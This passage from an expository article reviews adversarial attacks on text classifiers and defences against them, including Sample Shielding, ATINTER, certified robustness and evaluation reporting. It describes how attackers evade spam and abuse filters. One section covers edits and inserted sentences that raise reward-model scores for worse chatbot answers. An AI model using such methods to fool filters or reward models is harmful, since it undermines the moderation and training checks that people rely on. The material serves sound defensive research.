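where λ says how much meaning the writer would give up to reduce the risk. The corrected paraphrase has the highest score for any λ between 0.25 and 6. Below 0.25, the writer cares so little about being identified that the word replacements win. Above 6, the heavy paraphrase wins. This wide range suggests that most writers would choose the corrected paraphrase, even if they couldn't put an exact figure on their priorities.

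The risk estimates may be imprecise. If the writer tested 20 documents and the attacker identified the writer in four, the estimate is 0.20, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44, so the paraphrase's true risk might well exceed the limit of 0.25. With 100 identified out of 500, the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.24. Few people have 500 suitable documents, so a writer with a small test should set a stricter limit or rely on larger published tests of the same method. However, an average over many people's documents may not apply to someone with an unusual style.

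Wang's whistle-blower might reasonably put anonymity ahead of meaning, so λ could be above 6, which favours the heavy paraphrase. But that version reduces the risk only from 0.20 to 0.15, and a report that has lost nearly half of its facts may not persuade anyone to act. Removing one revealing detail from the corrected paraphrase might reduce the risk more while keeping more of the facts. If readers need every revealing detail, the writer has to decide whether to publish at all.

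## When the classifier is the side being defended

A company that filters spam or abusive messages has the opposite problem from an anonymous writer. It wants its classifier to give the right answer even after an attacker has altered the text, as in the spam example at the start. Many defences for such classifiers assume that the attacker changes the text very little, so they may offer less protection against strong perturbation than their published results suggest.

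### Small changes as a score

The assumption came from research on images, where the aim was a change that people can't perceive. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that imperceptibility is hard to measure in text, so researchers set a perturbation budget using a stand-in measure of distance.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, looked for the fewest word replacements that would make a classifier err, because they expected smaller changes to preserve the meaning better. Their program, TAMPERS, replaces words until the classifier errs, then restores as many of the original words as it can while the classifier still errs. The table compares TAMPERS with three other programs on two collections of reviews. The similarity scores come from sentence embeddings.

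| Program | Words changed, IMDB | Similarity, IMDB | Words changed, Yelp | Similarity, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8.7% | 91.4 | 10.6% | 88.5 |
| PWWS | 5.1% | 87.9 | 7.5% | 87.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 6.6% | 91.7 | 6.8% | 89.7 |
| TAMPERS | 2.3% | 93.5 | 4.3% | 89.1 |

The IMDB reviews average 225 words, so TAMPERS changed about five words in each. It misled the classifier on 99.6% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly. But changing fewer words didn't always preserve more of the meaning. PWWS changed fewer words than TextFooler on both collections but had lower similarity scores. In one example, TAMPERS changed only one word out of 17, turning "a good film" into "a harmless film", but the word it replaced expressed most of the reviewer's verdict.

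When researchers rank attacks by how few words they change, defenders prepare for attacks that change few words. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object that this criterion has little to do with real abuse. Someone sending a hateful message wants it to pass the filter and still be understood. Chen and colleagues therefore rank misleading the filter, preserving the meaning and needing few queries above small changes and fluent writing. They still give fluency some weight, since spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

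### Voting over random samples

Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, built a defence that relies on attackers' tendency to change little of a text. Their method, Sample Shielding, draws many random samples from a text, each containing 30% of its words or sentences. The classifier labels each sample separately, and the majority label becomes the final prediction. If the attacker has altered only a few words, many samples should not include those words.

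Suppose a text has 100 words and each sample contains 30 of them. If the attacker has altered two words, the chance that a sample contains neither is

70/100 × 69/99 ≈ 0.488,

because the first altered word has to be among the 70 left out, and the second among the remaining 69 places. With 30 altered words, the same multiplication has 30 terms and comes to about 2 in a million.

| Altered words in the text | Average number in a sample | Samples with none |
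|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 48.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 9 | 0.0002% |

Sampling doesn't change the average share of altered words, which is 2% in both the text and the samples in the second row, and 30% in both in the last. The method benefits from chance, which leaves some samples with no altered words when the text has few of them. When 30 words are altered, nearly every sample contains between 5 and 13 of them, so there are no clean samples to outvote the rest.

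The attacks in the experiment changed about 10% of the words on average. At that rate, only about one sample in 43 from a 100-word text would be clean, so clean samples can't fully explain why the defence worked well. These attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes an error, which probably leaves many texts so close to the decision boundary that removing most of the words undoes the attack.

The next table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier on IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, with words as the unit of sampling. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 91% without the defence and 81 to 87% with it.

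| Defence and attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No defence | 1% |
| Sample Shielding, attacker unaware of it | 74% |
| Sample Shielding, attacker aware, classified again with new samples | 80% |
| Sample Shielding, attacker aware, judged on the attacker's own copy | 18% |

The last two rows concern attackers who run their own copy of the shielded classifier and submit only the finished text to the website. The copy draws new samples for every query, so its answer on a borderline text varies. A search that stops at the first error can therefore stop at a text that the copy misclassified only because of the samples it drew. The website draws its own samples and usually classifies that text correctly.

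This makes the 80% less reassuring than it looks. An attacker who wanted a safety margin could keep changing the text until the copy erred on repeated draws, which Rusert and Srinivasan did not test. They accept that attackers will have to make larger changes, but argue that this will risk changing the meaning. That is reasonable for word replacement but less convincing for paraphrase, which can change most of the wording and keep most of the sense.

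The defence also needs long texts. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, retested it on short ones. On sentences averaging nine words, accuracy without any attack fell from 92.4% to 76.8%. On a task that requires comparing two statements, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A 30% sample of a nine-word sentence has about three words, so it may leave out a word that reverses the meaning, such as "not".

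### Undoing the change

Gupta and colleagues proposed a different defence, a language model called ATINTER that rewrites each text before the classifier receives it. They trained it on texts that TextFooler had altered, with the original as the correct output. The training pairs included the intermediate versions from each attack, so the model also learned to repair partly altered texts. Other pairs used the same unaltered text as input and output, to teach the model to leave normal writing alone.

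The results below are for TextFooler. "Withstood" means the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack failed.

| Texts | Accuracy without attack, before and after adding ATINTER | Withstood, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 92.4% → 92.0% | 4.8% → 24.0% |
| News (AG News) | 94.9% → 94.7% | 18.2% → 73.0% |
| Pairs of statements (MNLI) | 83.5% → 83.0% | 1.1% → 16.1% |

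ATINTER barely reduces accuracy on unattacked text, which is its main advantage over random sampling. It also works with classifiers it wasn't trained for. The version trained on film sentences raised the share of news texts that withstood the attack from 18.2% to 30.8%. Larger rewriting models did better. Across five attacks on the film sentences, the average share that withstood attack rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter model to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one, though most attacks still succeeded.

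All five attacks replaced words or altered characters. ATINTER helped against character edits even though it was trained only on word replacements, but it made almost no difference against BAE, whose replacements fit their context (33.9% before, 34.2% after). ATINTER may also struggle against larger rewrites, because a fluent paraphrase contains no odd word to repair and ATINTER has learned to leave fluent text unchanged. It might still learn to turn a paraphrase into a version that the classifier labels correctly, but nobody in the study trained or tested it for that.

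### What a certificate covers

Both of these defences might fail against an attack that no one has tried yet. Certified robustness is meant to remove that doubt by proving that no alteration of a specified kind can change the classifier's answer. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, give a typical definition for word replacement. Each word w has a set S(w) of permitted substitutes, here up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a word embedding. The attacker may keep each word or replace it with a member of its set. The classifier f is certified on a text x if

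f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ that the attacker can make in this way.

This doesn't limit the number of replacements. In a ten-word sentence with eight substitutes for each word, the attacker can choose among 9¹⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion, many of which replace every word. The changes are small only in that each replacement stays close to the original word.

Checking every version is impractical, so certification methods calculate how far the classifier's output could move. Let δ be the change in the numbers that represent the text. Bouri and colleagues use a bound M on the output's slope and a bound T on its curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself can change. With a single input number, the output moves by at most

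M|δ| + ½T|δ|².

If M is 2, T is 4 and δ is 0.5, the limit is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Each label's score can then fall or rise by at most 1.5, so a label that leads by more than 3 points is safe. Training penalises large values of M and T, which encourages smoother classifiers.

According to the paper, adding the curvature term gives a tighter guarantee. But M, as the paper defines it, already limits the slope everywhere, so the first term alone is enough to show that the output can't move by more than 1. Adding a second term only loosens that limit. Penalising curvature may still produce a better classifier, but that would need to be tested by experiment.

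The paper reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on questions from Yahoo Answers. In the results table, this figure is the classifier's accuracy under one attack, PSO, on 1,000 texts that it had already labelled correctly. PSO failed to find an error in 90.7% of these texts, but this doesn't prove that no error exists. PSO also takes its substitutes from a different source, so some may lie outside the sets that the guarantee covers.

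The next table covers one type of neural network. It shows the estimated share of all texts that each classifier would get right under attack, which is this figure multiplied by ordinary accuracy. GBM is an earlier method that limits only the slope.

| Texts and training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PSO, if right before | Estimated share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, standard | 72.6% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
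| Yahoo, GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Yahoo, S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| IMDB, standard | 89.7% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| IMDB, GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| IMDB, S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |

On Yahoo, S-GBT's lead over GBM shrinks from 23.4 points to about 8. On IMDB it disappears, because S-GBT makes so many more mistakes on unaltered reviews. With a second type of network, S-GBT still leads on both. These estimates assume that the paper scored every method the same way.

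The guarantee doesn't cover reorganised sentences. Its definition compares the two texts position by position, so both must have the same number of words, which rules out even changing "at a loss" to "unable". "When the office closed, we went home" and "We went home when the office closed" have the same number of words, but the guarantee would apply only if "we" were a permitted substitute for "when", "went" for "the", and so on. The classifier may well give both sentences the same label, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Bouri and colleagues describe their method as suited to changes of fixed length and leave deletions and other changes of length to future work.

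A certificate also depends on which words the substitution sets contain. If "bad" counted as a substitute for "good", as it does in the word embedding behind Mutant-X, the certificate would require the classifier to keep calling a review positive after "bad" replaced "good", even if the swap made the review negative.

### Why small changes still matter

Small changes are still a reasonable test. A classifier that errs after one harmless replacement is unreliable, however well it handles paraphrases. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that such errors are common. In the successful results of three existing attacks on news articles and film reviews, between 17% and 67% had changed just one word, depending on the attack and the collection. For example, adding "online" to business stories repeatedly made a classifier label them as technology.

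To measure this weakness, Xu and colleagues take each word in the classifier's vocabulary and calculate κ, the share of correctly classified sentences whose label changes when that word replaces some other word. They define the classifier's robustness as

ρ = 1 − average κ.

For a BERT classifier, ρ was 90.9% on news and 83.8% on film reviews, so a single word could, on average, change the label of about 9% of the news texts and 16% of the reviews. The measure somewhat overstates the classifier's vulnerability because it ignores meaning. If replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" changes a review's label, that counts against the classifier even though the label should change.

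Their own attack does check for similar meaning and fluent wording. It misled the classifier on 93.5% of the film reviews with one change each, and readers judged that 93% of the altered reviews in a sample kept their original label. TextFooler, which could change several words, succeeded on 72.4%, but readers thought only 69% of its reviews kept their label. Multiplying these figures gives valid success rates of roughly 87% and 50%, so the attack that made smaller changes was the more serious one in this case.

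When Xu and colleagues added sentences with one replaced word to the training data, their attack's success rate on news fell from 82.7% to 33.7%, and accuracy on unaltered text rose slightly. The three older attacks, which may change several words, also succeeded less often in 20 of 24 tests. Defending against small changes therefore gives some protection against larger ones of the same kind.

### Successes that shouldn't count

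Many of the errors that attackers seem to cause are correct labels for text whose meaning has changed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, cite a review that praised a film as a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", for which a negative label is arguably correct.

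People rated whether the edits had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot, which uses a genetic search, averaged 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of Alzantot's had more errors than the originals.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler with stricter rules. Each replacement word had to be much closer to the original word, the whole text had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and the edits could not add grammatical errors.

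| Reviews | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film sentences (MR) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

Classifiers evidently handle careful synonym replacement much better than the original figures suggest. But a similarity threshold of 0.98 probably also rejects many faithful rewrites because their wording differs too much from the original. Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would handle paraphrases that preserve meaning and grammar.

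The stricter rules also changed how the search methods compared. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than Alzantot's because TextFooler accepted worse replacements. With the same rules for both, Alzantot's search was slightly more successful, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

### Training on several kinds of change

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether a defence against one kind of change carries over to all others. If it did, defenders could train on whichever kind was easiest to produce. The paper covers models that score texts, including rerankers, which order search results by relevance, and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. An editing attack succeeds if it gives an irrelevant passage or a worse answer the top score.

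They compared several forms of extra training. One taught the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. A combined version used simple typing and word edits, word swaps chosen to mislead the model, small shifts in the numbers that represent each word, and inserted text. It left out paraphrases because they had helped so little on their own. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the average number of edits needed, counting failed attacks as 512, the maximum allowed. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text raised its score.

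| Model and extra training | Simple edits succeed | Word swaps that fit the context succeed | Inserted sentence raises score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, none | 94.2% (122) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Reranker, paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% |
| Reranker, combined | 80.8% (273) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |
| Reward model, none | 93.3% (98) | 99.3% (49) | 2.3% |
| Reward model, paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 98.7% (61) | 2.2% |
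| Reward model, combined | 62.7% (276) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training usually gave the best protection, with little or no loss in the models' ordinary performance. Most editing attacks still succeeded eventually, but they needed more edits. A tester limited to 100 edits would have concluded that the models were far safer than they were.

Tamber and colleagues show that training on paraphrases does little against small edits and insertions. They never attacked the models with paraphrases, so their results don't show whether this training, or the combined training, would protect against large rewrites. Their other results suggest caution about assuming either answer, because rerankers trained on simple edits became slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences, and rerankers trained on insertions became slightly more vulnerable to simple edits.

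### Reporting accuracy across kinds and sizes of change

A single robustness figure is therefore not very informative. A useful report gives accuracy at several sizes of change, as a security evaluation curve does. It uses a separate curve for each kind of change, because replacing a tenth of the words and reordering a tenth of the sentences can't be measured on the same scale.

The kinds of alteration also need exact definitions. The program *perturber* (2026) applies 68 standard alterations to text, grouped in 11 families. According to its documentation, researchers usually write their own versions, and small differences between these make results hard to compare. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) likewise argue for a common framework for automatic tests in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*.

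The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of classifiers. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) uses two common measures: the drop in performance, and the attack success rate, which counts only answers that were right before the attack. Suppose one filter is right on 90% of unaltered messages and an attack overturns 20% of those correct answers, while another is right on 70% and the attack overturns 10% of them. The second filter has the lower attack success rate and the smaller drop (7 points instead of 18), but after the attack it is right on only 63% of messages, compared with 72% for the first. Reporting accuracy on all texts, before and after the attack, would show this difference.

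It also matters whether the tester made the alterations against the classifier under test. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls a test targeted if they did, and static if it reuses texts that fooled another model. Static tests take little compute and give every classifier the same texts, but perturbations that fool one model often fail against another, so a good score may only mean that the texts suited a different target. If a defence involves chance, as Sample Shielding does, the attacker should have to succeed on repeated draws. Human readers should check a sample from each test, because a change in the classifier's label is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same.

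The invented figures below show how such a report might look, for texts that readers agreed had kept their meaning.

| Change | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 89% |
| 2% of words replaced | 90% | 85% |
| 10% of words replaced | 84% | 78% |
| Half of the sentences reorganised | 68% | 80% |
| Whole text paraphrased | 55% | 76% |

A would score higher than B at every size on a benchmark limited to word replacement. A company whose attackers can paraphrase would be better off with B if enough of the messages it receives have been altered, even though B makes more mistakes on ordinary messages. If every message is either unaltered or fully paraphrased, A gets more right overall until about one message in eight is a paraphrase.
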